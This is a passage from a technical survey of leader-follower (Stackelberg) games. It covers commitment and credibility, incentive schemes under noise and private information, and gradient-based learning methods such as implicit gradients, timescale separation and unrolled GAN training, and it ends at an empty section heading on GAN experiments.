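*Credibility in Stackelberg games* (1984) calls a strategy fully credible if it satisfies the principle of optimality. In the river example, this means that the announced action must still be the leader's best choice when the time comes to take it, whatever the follower has done. Only u = x₂/3 qualifies, and it gives the same result as deciding stage by stage. A leader who must be fully credible in this sense therefore loses all the benefit of memory and commitment.

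A leader may also intend from the start to break its word. *Optimal open loop cheating in dynamic reversed Linear–Quadratic Stackelberg games* (1999) studies a leader who announces a future action, watches the follower react and may then do something else. Suppose the leader in the river example can announce only a number, but the follower believes it. The leader announces that it will remove ½, so the follower removes ¼, and the leader then removes ¼ too. The leader's cost is 0.5, compared with 0.545 for the best honest schedule. The follower expected a cost of 0.125 but gets 0.3125, so it is unlikely to believe the next announcement.

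A leader who announces the affine rule has no reason to cheat a follower who complies, because it already reaches its team cost.

### Reasons to believe the leader

The commitment assumption is sometimes clearly reasonable. A utility can bill its customers at its published tariff, and a court or regulator can stop it from charging more. A municipality's threat to pollute its own river would be much harder to believe.

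When nobody enforces the leader's announced rule, a smooth rule helps because it prescribes small responses to small deviations. Zheng and Basar preferred affine rules partly because such rules lack the "explicit threat property" of discontinuous ones. But a mild incentive requires the leader to know the follower's cost accurately. Suppose the follower's effort in the two-step river costs it 2v², not the v² the leader assumed. Under the affine rule, the follower then removes only 0.139, and the leader's cost rises to 0.534, above the 0.512 it would get by deciding stage by stage. The dumping rule would still make the follower remove exactly ¼, provided the follower believed it and the leader measured x₂ perfectly.

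The leader can also commit for only one stage at a time, but it then needs better information than the state alone provides. Zheng and colleagues consider a game in which the leader makes a new announcement at every stage and can observe the follower's current action before choosing its own. They call the game completely incentive controllable if, at every stage and in every state, the leader can respond to any unwanted action in a way that leaves the follower worse off than if it had complied. When the leader sees the follower's actions perfectly, it achieves its team cost. Under the conditions they give, an affine rule of this kind remains optimal if the game restarts from a later stage.

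Repetition may give the leader a reason to keep its word. Ho and Tolwinski (1982), in *Credibility and rationality of players strategies in multilevel games*, study threats in a reversed game that the players repeat infinitely often. In the river example, suppose the players face the same two-step problem every year, and a follower who sees the leader break its word expects u = x₂/3 from then on. The leader would then lose about 0.009 in every later year by breaking its word. It loses only 0.0002, once, by keeping the affine rule after the deviation to x₂ = 0.7, so even a leader who cares very little about next year will keep the rule. Carrying out the dumping threat would lose it about 4.6, which would take more than 500 years to recover.

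This reasoning assumes there is always another year. If both players know which year is the last, the leader has no future trust to protect in that year. It then has no reason to protect trust in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. A leader that deals with many followers may still care about its reputation, since the others can see how it treats each one. Central banks have the same concern when they announce an inflation policy. Basar and Salmon (1987), in *Credibility and the value of information transmission*, solve for the optimal Stackelberg policy in a model of this kind.

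Some models restrict the leader because of this objection. *Welfare Implications of Leadership in a Resource Market under Bilateral Monopoly* (2011) models trade in an exhaustible resource between countries and imposes a "credibility condition" on the leader's strategy, which removes the strategy's time inconsistency.

### When the leader pays for its incentives

In much recent work the leader offers money instead of adjusting its own action. Because a payment enters the follower's cost directly, the difficulty at h = 0 disappears. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies a planner that must learn the costs of many agents. It shows that when the planner already knows those costs, an affine payment to each agent can enforce the social optimum. The price per unit of agent i's action is minus the agent's marginal cost at the target. Separate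 prices also solve the earlier problem of two plants that should clean different amounts.

They also prove that the affine scheme charges the agents least among working schemes in which each agent's charge is a convex function of its own action. All such schemes must have the same value and slope at the target. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so the straight line gives the lowest charge for every other action.

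The theory of the 1980s generally took the desired outcome as given and did not count what the leader paid to obtain it. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2026) includes the payments in the leader's cost. One of its motivating examples is the Swiss transmission operator, which pays power plants and local grid operators to support the grid's voltage. The payment formula depends on the voltage and stays fixed for long periods, while the participants respond to current conditions.

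In the simplest version, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bv(k), where only the follower acts. The leader wants the state to stay at a target. If e is the difference between the state and the target, the leader pays the follower θev, so the price per unit of effort depends on the error. The costs in each period are

- leader: Qe² + θev
- follower: Rv² − θev

The follower considers only the current period and chooses v = θe/(2R). Half of what it receives covers its effort and the other half is profit. If A is not 1 and the resulting system is stable, the leader's best choice over a long horizon is

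θ = QB/(A − 1).

The choice of θ does not depend on R, because a follower with a higher R does less for the same θ but also receives less, and the two effects cancel. This is useful because R is usually private information, although the leader still needs a rough idea of R to check that the system will be stable.

With A = 0.4, B = Q = R = 1 and a target of 1, the best θ is −5/3. The state settles at 0.58, and the leader's cost per period is 0.42, compared with 1 if the leader pays nothing. If R doubles, θ stays the same, but the state settles at 0.41 and the leader's cost rises to 0.59. The leader could bring the state closer to the target by paying more, but the extra payment would outweigh the benefit of the added accuracy.

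The result depends on the follower being short-sighted. A follower that looked ahead would notice that it earns money only while there is an error, so it might have a reason to let the error persist. Matt and colleagues leave this case for later work.

Xiang and Shi (2026), in *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty*, study a leader with many followers and an unknown disturbance in its own dynamics. They treat the disturbance as an opponent that tries to raise the leader's cost but incurs a penalty of γ² times the disturbance's squared size. The leader first computes the actions it wants everyone to take against the worst disturbance, then looks for incentives that lead the followers to choose those actions themselves.

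With many followers, each has little effect on the average, so each can decide using its own information and a prediction of the average. The followers then do approximately what the leader wants, and the gap shrinks to zero as the number of followers grows. The leader needs a separate control for each follower, and the method requires that the size of the noise in a follower's state does not depend on that state or on anyone's actions.

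## What changes when the players see different things or the state is noisy?

In the two-step river, the leader can work out exactly how much the follower removed, because x₂ = 1 − v. Suppose that rain or an upstream spill also changes the amount of waste, so that

x₂ = 1 − v + θ,

where θ is random with mean zero and variance s². Each player now minimises its expected cost. If x₂ turns out to be 0.7 instead of the planned 0.75, the follower may have cleaned too much, or less waste may have arrived than usual. A leader who sees only x₂ can't tell which.

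### What noise costs the leader

The indirect method relies on choosing among many representations of the same strategy. Staňková and De Schutter point out that with noise, each strategy has only one representation, so the method no longer works.

If the leader controlled both players, it would still set v = 1/4 and u = x₂/3, at a cost of 1/2 + 2s²/3. But a self-interested follower removes 1/4 only if the slope of a linear rule is 1/2, and that rule costs the leader 1/2 + 3s²/4. In general, noise adds

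[(1 − p)² + 2p²]s²

to the leader's cost under a linear rule with slope p. The first term comes from variation in the waste that is left, and the second from variation in the leader's own effort. The sum is smallest at p = 1/3, so the best slope for dealing with noise is not the one that gives the follower the right incentive.

| Leader's rule | Cost without noise | Cost at s² = 0.1 | Cost at s² = 1 |
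|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.545 | 0.645 | 1.545 |
| Stage by stage, u = x₂/3 | 0.509 | 0.576 | 1.176 |
| Linear rule with slope 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 1.250 |
| Best linear rule for each s² | 0.500 | 0.571 | 1.174 |
| Team solution | 0.500 | 0.567 | 1.167 |

Once s² exceeds about 0.107, the rule with slope 1/2 gives the leader a higher cost than deciding stage by stage. The best linear rule has a smaller slope, 0.41 at s² = 0.1 and 0.35 at s² = 1. Staňková and De Schutter also restrict the leader to linear rules in a noisy game with the same structure. The best coefficients depend on the noise that arrives before the leader acts, but not on later noise, which adds the same amount to the cost whatever the players do.

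These figures apply only to linear rules. With a nonlinear rule, the leader can in theory get as close to the team cost as it likes, provided θ is Gaussian and nothing limits the actions. It removes x₂/3 as usual but threatens an enormous reaction if x₂ falls more than k standard deviations below 3/4. Such a reading is extremely unlikely, but it becomes much more likely if the follower cleans slightly too much, so the threat can hold the follower's effort at 1/4. For large k, carrying out the threat adds about s/(2k) to the leader's expected cost. At s² = 0.1, k would have to be about 38 to match the best linear rule. The threat would then apply only when x₂ fell below about −11, which is impossible in a real river.

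The leader does not need such threats if it can observe v as well as x₂. It can announce

u = x₂/3 − (v − 1/4)/6.

The follower's best reply is 1/4, which makes the second term zero, so the leader's cost equals the team cost. The leader's loss therefore arises because it cannot separate the follower's action from the noise.

Likewise, in the continuous-time example of *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games*, a leader who also saw the noise could enforce its ideal outcome. With the numbers used earlier, it would only have to threaten to cut its own effort by 1/2 for as long as the follower deviates. The paper compares this outcome to the "first-best" in contract theory, where an employer can observe a worker's effort. A leader who sees only the output can achieve only the "second-best", like an employer who sees only the results.

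### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The leader in the noisy river cannot see the follower's action, but it does know everything the follower knew when it acted. Control theorists call this nested information. Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist at Bell Laboratories, showed in 1968 how hard a problem can become without it. His example has two players who act in turn and share the same cost, so they have no conflict of interest:

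- The starting state x₀ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
- The first player sees x₀ and chooses u₁, which gives x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
- The second player sees only y = x₁ + w, where w is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and chooses u₂.
- Both want to minimise the expected value of k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

The first player knows the state exactly but is penalized for changing it, while the second can act without penalty but sees the state only with noise. The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. No pair of linear rules is optimal for these two players, although a single controller who remembers everything would have a linear optimal rule under the same conditions.

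With σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best pair of linear rules has a cost of 0.96. The cost falls to 0.404 if the first player instead moves the state to 5 whenever x₀ is positive and to −5 whenever it is negative. The second player can then almost always tell from y which of the two values the state has, so nearly all the remaining cost is the first player's effort. Later numerical searches found staircase-shaped rules with a cost of about 0.167. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but did not find it. In 1986, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that a version with finitely many values is NP-complete.

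Linear rules do badly because the first player's action both changes the state and gives the second player information about x₀. The second effect is called signalling, and a few widely spaced values make a clearer signal than a linear rule does.

Witsenhausen later classified problems by what the players know. An information structure is classical if each player knows everything that earlier players knew. It is nonclassical if a player lacks some of that knowledge even though the earlier actions affect what it observes, as with the second player here. In 1972 Ho and Chu identified an intermediate class that is still easy to solve, in which a player must know what an earlier player knew only if the earlier player's action affects what the later one observes. The later player can then calculate the earlier action and subtract its effect from its own observation. What remains does not depend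 on anyone's actions, so there is nothing to signal. With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the best team rules are then linear, apart from a constant.

This matters for leader-follower games because the indirect method starts by finding the team solution. Without nested information, that can be as hard as Witsenhausen's problem, even before the leader accounts for the follower's own aims.

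Papavassilopoulos and Cruz use "nonclassical" in a different sense, for a control problem that is difficult because the derivative of the leader's rule appears in the dynamics. This can happen even when both players see the state perfectly, and Witsenhausen's problem contains no such derivative.

### Incentives when the leader knows more than the follower

Ho and colleagues give two reasons why a leader may care about the follower's action. The action may affect the leader's payoff directly, or it may reveal something only the follower knows. With nested information, only the first reason applies, and the leader can often use the same kind of affine incentive as in a game without noise.

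Basar (1984), in *Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information*, proved this for a leader who sees the follower's action v, everything the follower has observed (z), and perhaps some private information (y). The follower's cost must be strictly convex, and it must respond to the leader's action at the desired outcome. Some further continuity conditions also apply. The leader then has an optimal rule of the form

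u = uᵈ(z, y) − Q(z, y)[v − vᵈ(z)],

where uᵈ and vᵈ are the desired strategies. The rule is affine in the follower's action, but it may depend on z and y in a nonlinear way.

Private information can even create an incentive where none would otherwise exist. In Basar's numerical example, the follower's cost is

½u² + uv + 2v² + ux + 2vx,

where x is unknown. The follower sees z, which is x plus noise. The leader sees z and also has its own noisy reading of x, and y is the part of that reading that z does not predict. All three random quantities, x and the two noises, have mean zero and variance 1.

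Suppose the leader wants v = −z/2 and would rather not act itself. If u is always zero, the follower chooses only v = −z/4. A smooth incentive based on z and v alone cannot change this, because at the desired outcome a small change in u has no effect on the follower's expected cost, given z. But the leader can announce

u = 2zy(v + z/2).

If z is positive and the follower does too little, the leader raises u when y is high and lowers u when y is low. Because x tends to be high when y is high, this raises the expected value of ux in the follower's cost. The increase is just enough to make v = −z/2 the follower's best choice, and u is zero when the follower makes that choice.

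The leader may also have several followers and see only their combined effect. In the earlier example with two plants on the river, its reaction to the total gave both the same incentive. Basar (1989), in *Stochastic Incentive Problems with Partial Dynamic Information and Multiple Levels of Hierarchy*, studies a leader who observes

a = k₁a₁ + k₂a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the followers' actions. The weights k₁ and k₂ are random, and only the leader knows their values. If the leader sometimes sees mostly the first follower's action and sometimes mostly the second's, it can react with a different strength in each case. This gives the two followers different incentives on average.

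In Basar's model, the first follower also sees the second follower's action and can set an incentive for it. Under concavity and other conditions, the leader can obtain its desired outcome with a rule that is linear in a, even if its action has no direct effect on the second follower. Generally, neither of the two weights can be a constant multiple of the other. Basar found it ironic that the leader does better when the followers know less about the consequences of their actions. The followers must still know the probabilities, since they choose based on expected payoffs.

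### Separate measurements of the starting state

Information can be non-nested without giving anyone a reason to signal. In *Stackelberg Strategies in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Bagchi and Basar, 1981), each player makes its own noisy measurement of the starting state and bases all its later actions on that measurement alone. Neither player knows what the other measured, but there is no reason to signal because a player's actions can't affect what the other sees.

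With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, this game has exactly one Stackelberg solution, whatever the probability distributions. The leader has to estimate both the starting state and the follower's belief about it. If all the random quantities are Gaussian, the leader's strategy is affine in its measurement. The strategy is the open-loop schedule for the average starting state plus a correction proportional to the difference between the measurement and its expected value.

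In the river game, the leader's correction depends on what the follower knows. Suppose the starting waste averages 1 unit and the leader can measure it exactly. Whether or not the follower can also measure it, the leader plans to remove 3/11 of a unit when the waste is 1, as in the open-loop solution. If the follower can measure the waste exactly, the leader removes an extra 3/11 of a unit for every extra unit of waste. If the follower knows only the average, the leader removes an extra 1/3, because the follower won't deal with any of the unexpected waste.

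*Stochastic Linear Quadratic Stackelberg Differential Game with Overlapping Information* (2018) also obtains explicit strategies for both players, in a continuous-time game where their information partly overlaps. It combines the maximum principle with filtering, which estimates what a player cannot observe.

### Paying divisions to tell the truth

If only the follower has some important piece of information, the leader cannot specify the action it wants. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a firm whose headquarters divides a scarce resource between two divisions, but only the divisions know how productive they are. The divisions are the followers, but they act first, by reporting their productivity before headquarters decides.

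Suppose headquarters has 10 units to allocate between divisions A and B, and a division with productivity ξ earns ξu − ½u² from u units. If A's productivity is 12 and B's is 10, the best allocation gives 6 units to A and 4 to B. They earn 54 and 32, for a total of 86.

If A kept only its own earnings, it would have a reason to exaggerate. It could report 16, receive 8 units and earn 64, but B's earnings would fall to 18 and the firm's total to 82.

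Headquarters can prevent this by paying A a bonus equal to what B would earn from its allocation, calculated from B's report. A then receives 86 if it tells the truth and 82 if it reports 16. In effect, A's payoff becomes the same as the firm's, so A wants headquarters to know its true productivity. This holds even if A knows that B has lied, because A's payoff depends on B's report, not on B's true productivity. B gets a corresponding bonus.

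The bonuses may be expensive, but headquarters can subtract from A's bonus any amount that depends only on B's report without changing A's incentives. For example, it could subtract the 50 that B would earn with all 10 units. A's bonus then becomes a charge of 18, which is the amount B loses because A receives part of the resource.

The scheme does not stop the divisions from colluding. With the original bonuses, if B reports 14 instead of 10, B's total payoff falls by 4 but A's rises by 20. A could compensate B and still gain, at headquarters' expense.

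### Games in which private information keeps changing

The firm's divisions report only once. If the players instead keep learning different things as the game goes on, a strategy has to specify an action for every history a player might have seen. With two possible actions and two possible private states per player, each player has about 268 million possible histories by the tenth stage. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2015) explains that one generally cannot break such a game into stages as one can when everyone sees the same history.

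When players see different things, researchers separate what both players know from what each knows privately. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information and gives each player a rule that turns its private information into an action. The coordinator can summarise the past by a belief, meaning the probabilities of the players' private states given the common information. According to *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019), an early version of this method for games relies on an assumption that holds only for certain information structures.

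Vasal (2020), in *Stochastic Stackelberg games*, applies the idea to a defender who leads and an attacker who follows. Each has a private state with finitely many possible values, which changes randomly depending on that player's current state and both players' actions. Everyone sees the actions. The algorithm starts at the last stage, with these steps for every possible belief:

1. For each rule that the leader might use at this stage, find the follower's best rule, taking into account how the actions will change the belief.
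2. Choose the leader's best rule, given the follower's reply.
3. Record the value of the game to each player in each private state, and go back one stage.

A forward pass then starts from the initial belief, applies the rules and updates the belief after each action. The computation grows linearly with the number of stages, whereas the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially.

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so in practice one has to work with a finite selection. The equations at a given stage may also have no solution. In Vasal's security example, where the attacker has one of two fixed types, the computed strategies jump at certain beliefs.

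The leader also loses much of its power to commit, because Vasal's algorithm requires the leader's strategy to remain optimal after every history. In effect, the leader decides stage by stage, as in the feedback Stackelberg solution.

*Optimal Messaging Strategy for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (2025) solves a different version, in which a designer can send messages as well as act. The designer decides beforehand which strategy each agent should follow, then chooses the messages and actions that maximise its own reward while giving the agents no reason to deviate, whatever the common information turns out to be. Under certain assumptions about who knows what, the designer can find its best strategy by working backwards and solving a family of linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers can solve efficiently.

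Another approach is to consider only stationary strategies, which use the same rule at every stage. *Remote Estimation Games with Random Walk Processes* (2024) does this for a Stackelberg game in which both players have private information and the state keeps drifting. The restriction avoids the complications of signalling. The solution is optimal among stationary strategies, but a leader who could vary its rule over time might do better.

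## How do gradient methods take the order of play into account?

In most of the games described so far, the leader could calculate its strategy from formulas for both players' costs. A neural network has thousands or millions of adjustable parameters, and no formula gives their best values. Researchers train it by computing the gradient of its cost at the current parameters, taking a small step that lowers the cost, and repeating. If two networks play a leader-follower game, the leader needs a gradient that accounts for the follower's response.

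Here each player chooses one list of numbers, u or v, as the firms in the duopoly chose quantities. *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen) studies learning when the players also face a changing state.

### Two gradients for the leader

In simultaneous gradient play, each player lowers its own cost and treats the other's choice as fixed:

u ← u − η₁ ∂J₁/∂u, v ← v − η₂ ∂J₂/∂v.

The learning rates η₁ and η₂ set the step sizes. The players can stop only where both partial derivatives are zero, which is the first-order condition for a Nash equilibrium. These updates don't make either player the leader.

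A leader should expect v to change when it changes u. Let r(u) be the follower's best reply, and suppose that the follower's cost is flat there:

∂J₂/∂v = 0 at (u, r(u)).

This is true for every u near the current one, so the left side must stay at zero as u changes. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives ∂²J₂/∂v², and C for ∂²J₂/∂v∂u, which measures how the leader's choice shifts the follower's gradient. Then

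C + H r′(u) = 0, so r′(u) = −H⁻¹C.

The implicit function theorem guarantees that a smooth r exists near the current point if H has an inverse. The chain rule then gives the leader's total derivative, also called the implicit gradient:

dJ₁/du = ∂J₁/∂u − CᵀH⁻¹ ∂J₁/∂v.

The leader can compute this from derivatives at the current point, without solving for r. The second term has a counterpart in the open-loop control solution, where the leader treated the follower's optimality condition as a constraint with multiplier y. Here, H⁻¹ ∂J₁/∂v is, up to sign, the multiplier for the same kind of constraint.

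In the duopoly, the firms' costs are minus their profits, so J₁ = −q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) and J₂ = −q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂). This gives H = 2 and C = 1, so firm 2 cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit firm 1 makes.

| Outputs (q₁, q₂) | Partial derivative, −12 + 2q₁ + q₂ | Total derivative, −12 + 1.5q₁ + q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4), the Nash equilibrium | 0 | −2 |
| (6, 3), the Stackelberg solution | 3 | 0 |

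At (4, 4), a firm that follows its partial derivative keeps its output unchanged, while one that follows its total derivative raises it. At (6, 3), the total derivative is zero, but firm 1 would produce less if it followed its partial derivative. This is the same incentive to abandon its commitment that firm 1 faced earlier.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, ran both methods on a duopoly with random noise in every gradient. The price was 100 minus total output, and unit costs were 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower. Under simultaneous play, their outputs settled at the Nash equilibrium of about 31 and 34. When the leader used the total derivative, its output rose to 46 and the follower's fell to 26. The leader's equilibrium profit is an eighth higher than under simultaneous play, as in the smaller duopoly, where it rose from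 16 to 18.

### What counts as a local solution

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, so gradient methods look for local solutions. Fiez and colleagues called theirs a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The fuller definition, in Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, has four conditions:

- ∂J₂/∂v = 0
- H is positive definite
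- dJ₁/du = 0
- the second total derivative d²J₁/du² is positive definite

A positive definite matrix means that the cost curves upwards in every direction. The first two conditions ensure that the follower is at a strict local minimum of its cost. The last two do the same for the leader, given that the follower adjusts to any small change in the leader's action. At (6, 3) in the duopoly, H is 2 and the leader's second total derivative is 1, so all four conditions hold.

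### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a zero-sum game, the follower gains what the leader loses, so J₁ = f and J₂ = −f. The best-known example in machine learning is the generative adversarial network (GAN). A generator produces samples such as images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real data. The generator is the leader because the aim is to train one that does well against the best discriminator.

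In a zero-sum game, ∂f/∂v is zero at the follower's best reply, so the extra term in the total derivative disappears. Simultaneous and leader-follower play therefore have the same stationary points wherever H is invertible, but they may converge to different ones.

Take the function

f(u, v) = −u² + 5uv − v²,

which comes from Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, since the leader could lower f by moving u while v stayed at 0. But the follower would respond with v = 5u/2, which makes f equal to 5.25u². The leader therefore does best to stay at 0, and the origin is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

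Under simultaneous play with equal learning rates and very small steps, the players circle the origin forever. With steps of 0.05 they spiral outwards, with their distance from the origin growing by about 2.6 percent a step. The leader's total derivative is 10.5u for any v, so a leader who uses it moves straight toward 0, and the follower converges to 0 too.

The general proof looks at small displacements from a resting point. They change at a rate of minus the Jacobian times the displacement, where the Jacobian contains the derivatives of the two players' gradients. With subscripts for derivatives of f, its blocks are

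| Method | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | fᵤᵤ, fᵤᵥ | −fᵥᵤ, −fᵥᵥ |
| Leader-follower play | S, 0 | −fᵥᵤ, −fᵥᵥ |

where S = fᵤᵤ − fᵤᵥfᵥᵥ⁻¹fᵥᵤ is the leader's second total derivative.

The zero appears because a small change in v changes the partial derivative in the leader's total derivative by fᵤᵥ and the correction by −fᵤᵥfᵥᵥ⁻¹fᵥᵥ = −fᵤᵥ, and these cancel. The matrix is therefore block triangular, and its eigenvalues are those of S and −fᵥᵥ. Both of these matrices are symmetric, so the eigenvalues are real and the players do not circle the point as they approach it. The point attracts the players exactly when all the eigenvalues are positive, that is, when the second-order conditions for a differential Stackelberg equilibrium hold.

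The 2019 paper proved that every attracting point is such an equilibrium, and the 2020 paper proved that every such equilibrium is attracting. Fiez and colleagues also showed that, with small enough steps and exact gradients, if the players converge to a resting point, it is almost surely such an equilibrium. This result does not guarantee that the players converge.

They also bounded the local speed of convergence using the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In the example these eigenvalues are 10.5 and 2, so the bound guarantees that the distance shrinks by a factor of 100 within 97 steps.

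Every strict local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. At a Nash point, fᵤᵤ and −fᵥᵥ are both positive definite. S is the sum of fᵤᵤ and a positive semidefinite matrix, so S is also positive definite. The example above shows that the converse is false.

Researchers had regarded the non-Nash points that attract simultaneous play as meaningless and designed methods to avoid them. Fiez and colleagues showed that some of these points are leader-follower solutions. If each player chooses a single number, every such point at which the follower is at a strict local optimum is a leader-follower solution. The determinant of the simultaneous Jacobian is then −fᵥᵥ times S. The determinant is positive because the point attracts simultaneous play, and −fᵥᵥ is positive because the follower is at a strict local optimum, so S is positive too.

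### What goes wrong when the game is not zero-sum

In other games the zero block generally disappears, and leader-follower play may be attracted to a point that solves neither player's problem. Suppose

J₁ = 3u²/2 − 5v²/2, J₂ = uv − v²/2.

The leader's total derivative is 3u − 5v. With equal learning rates, u and v spiral into the origin, even though the follower's cost with u fixed at 0 is at a maximum there. This happens because the leader's updates to u keep driving v back toward 0. If the follower learns more than three times as fast as the leader, the origin no longer attracts the pair.

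Fiez and colleagues proved local convergence to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium in general-sum games under the extra condition that the symmetric part of the Jacobian is positive definite at the equilibrium. They could not rule out other attracting points, and the players may also settle into a repeating cycle.

### Letting the leader move slowly

The total derivative describes how a follower at its best reply would adjust, but a follower that learns by gradient steps is usually not at its best reply. Fiez and colleagues therefore made the leader learn on a slower timescale than the follower. In the duopoly run, the leader's learning rate at step k was 1/k and the follower's was 1/k^(2/3), so by step 1,000 the leader's rate was a tenth of the follower's.

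With small steps, the two updates approximate a pair of differential equations:

u̇ = −ε dJ₁/du, v̇ = −∂J₂/∂v, with ε close to zero.

Control theorists call this a singularly perturbed system and analyse it in two parts. Over a short time, the leader's variable u hardly changes, so the follower's variable v settles at r(u). Over a time of order 1/ε, u changes too, but v adjusts fast enough to stay close to r(u). The leader is then doing ordinary minimisation, by descending the function J₁(u, r(u)).

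Fiez and colleagues proved that, under some smoothness conditions, players with noisy gradients converge with probability one if they start close enough to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. The noise must also average zero. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite, so that the players can cover any distance, but quickly enough for the sum of their squares to be finite, so that the effect of the noise fades.

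Convergence from any starting point needs much stronger assumptions. For each choice the leader makes, the follower's learning must lead to the same reply wherever it starts, and the leader's slow descent must have only one end point. These assumptions are hard to justify for neural networks.

### Avoiding the full matrix of second derivatives

If the follower has a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Fiez and colleagues therefore compute H⁻¹ ∂J₁/∂v with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors. Software can compute these products without storing H.

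A discriminator's H is also often close to having no inverse, so the method uses H + ρI instead, where ρ is positive and I is the identity matrix. This makes the calculation stable but causes the leader to underestimate the follower's reaction. In the duopoly with ρ = 2, firm 1 expects firm 2 to cut output by a quarter of a unit, rather than half a unit, for each extra unit firm 1 produces, so firm 1 produces 4.8 units instead of 6. As ρ grows, firm 1's output approaches the Nash output of 4.

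An earlier method needs no inverse. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, let the generator simulate K gradient steps of the discriminator. If vᴷ(u, v) is where those steps would end, the generator lowers

f(u, vᴷ(u, v)),

and its gradient takes into account how u affects each simulated step. The discriminator then takes one ordinary step from its real position v. With K = 0 this is standard training, and larger values of K come closer to a true best reply, at the cost of more computation. The gradient still involves second derivatives, but automatic differentiation handles them one step at a time.

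In the duopoly, the same method produces the following outcomes when firm 2's simulated steps have a learning rate of 0.1.

| Simulated steps K | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | 4.29 | 3.86 | 16.53 |
| 5 | 5.16 | 3.42 | 17.64 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 3.15 | 17.95 |
| no limit | 6.00 | 3.00 | 18.00 |

When K is at least 1 but finite, the players stop at neither the Nash equilibrium nor the Stackelberg solution. Fiez and colleagues made a similar observation about LOLA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018), a method in which a player anticipates one learning step of its opponent. LOLA replaces the H⁻¹ in the total derivative with the follower's learning rate.

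Another method needs even less computation. The follower takes many real steps between the leader's steps, and the leader uses only its partial derivative. Metz and colleagues showed that this works for a GAN because ∂f/∂v is zero once the discriminator is fully trained, so ignoring the follower's reaction doesn't change the leader's gradient.

Outside zero-sum games, a faster follower does not make the other player a leader. In the duopoly, suppose firm 2 always adjusts completely before firm 1 moves again. If firm 1 follows its partial derivative, it still stops at the Nash output of 4, because that derivative ignores firm 2's response, which affects firm 1's profit even when firm 2 is at its own optimum.

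### How much faster must the follower learn?

Jin and colleagues studied this shortcut for zero-sum games and gave their own definition of a local solution. At a local minimax point (u\*, v\*), v\* is a local maximum of f(u\*, v), and for every small enough distance d, u\* is a local minimum of

the largest value of f(u, v) over all v within d of v\*.

*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets this as infinitesimal robust optimisation, in which the leader guards against the worst small change the follower could make.

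Strict local minimax points are the differential Stackelberg equilibria of zero-sum games, but the definition of a local minimax point also covers flat cases. For example, if f = sin(u + v), the follower can always return u + v to π/2 after the leader makes a small change. Every point with that sum is therefore a local minimax point, though none is strict. The game has no local Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

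Let τ = η₂/η₁ be the ratio of the follower's learning rate to the leader's. The next table gives the eigenvalues of the Jacobian for simultaneous play in the example f = −u² + 5uv − v².

| τ | Eigenvalues | What the players do near the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 ± 3.2i | spiral away |
| 1 | ±4.6i | circle |
| 4 | 3 ± 8.7i | spiral in |
| 30 | 14.5 and 43.5 | approach without circling |
| 100 | 11.2 and 186.8 | approach without circling |

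As τ grows, the smaller eigenvalue tends to 10.5, the leader's second total derivative. Having the follower update quickly has much the same effect as the correction term, and neither player has to compute second derivatives.

Jin and colleagues proved that as τ goes to infinity, the points that attract the players are exactly the strict local minimax points, except possibly where fᵥᵥ is not invertible. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, pointed out that control theorists had long known this result from singularly perturbed systems.

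An infinite ratio can't be used in practice, so Fiez and Ratliff looked for a finite one. They proved that every differential Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game attracts the players once the ratio τ exceeds a finite threshold. Under a regularity condition, any other resting point stops attracting them when τ is large enough. The equilibrium's threshold is 1 in the example above and 2 in one of their own examples, where each player chooses two numbers.

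In another of their games, a resting point that is not an equilibrium attracts the players whenever τ is below 2. From the same starting position, the players converged to that point at τ = 0.75 and to a nearby Nash equilibrium at τ = 5 and τ = 12.

The theorem does not supply a safe ratio before training, because computing its threshold requires knowing the resting point. A drawback of a high ratio is that the leader must take very small steps, since the follower overshoots if its own steps are too large.

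Changing the ratio τ does not help if f has no curvature in the follower's direction. In a GAN with one parameter per player, u and v, f is approximately a constant times uv near the solution, so the eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every τ. A gradient penalty adds the missing curvature by penalizing the discriminator when small changes in its input change its output sharply. Fiez and Ratliff proved that with this penalty, players starting near the solution converge to it for every positive τ, provided that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly and some regularity conditions hold. Stability also requires the discriminator to have at least half as many parameters as the generator.

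### Experiments with GANs

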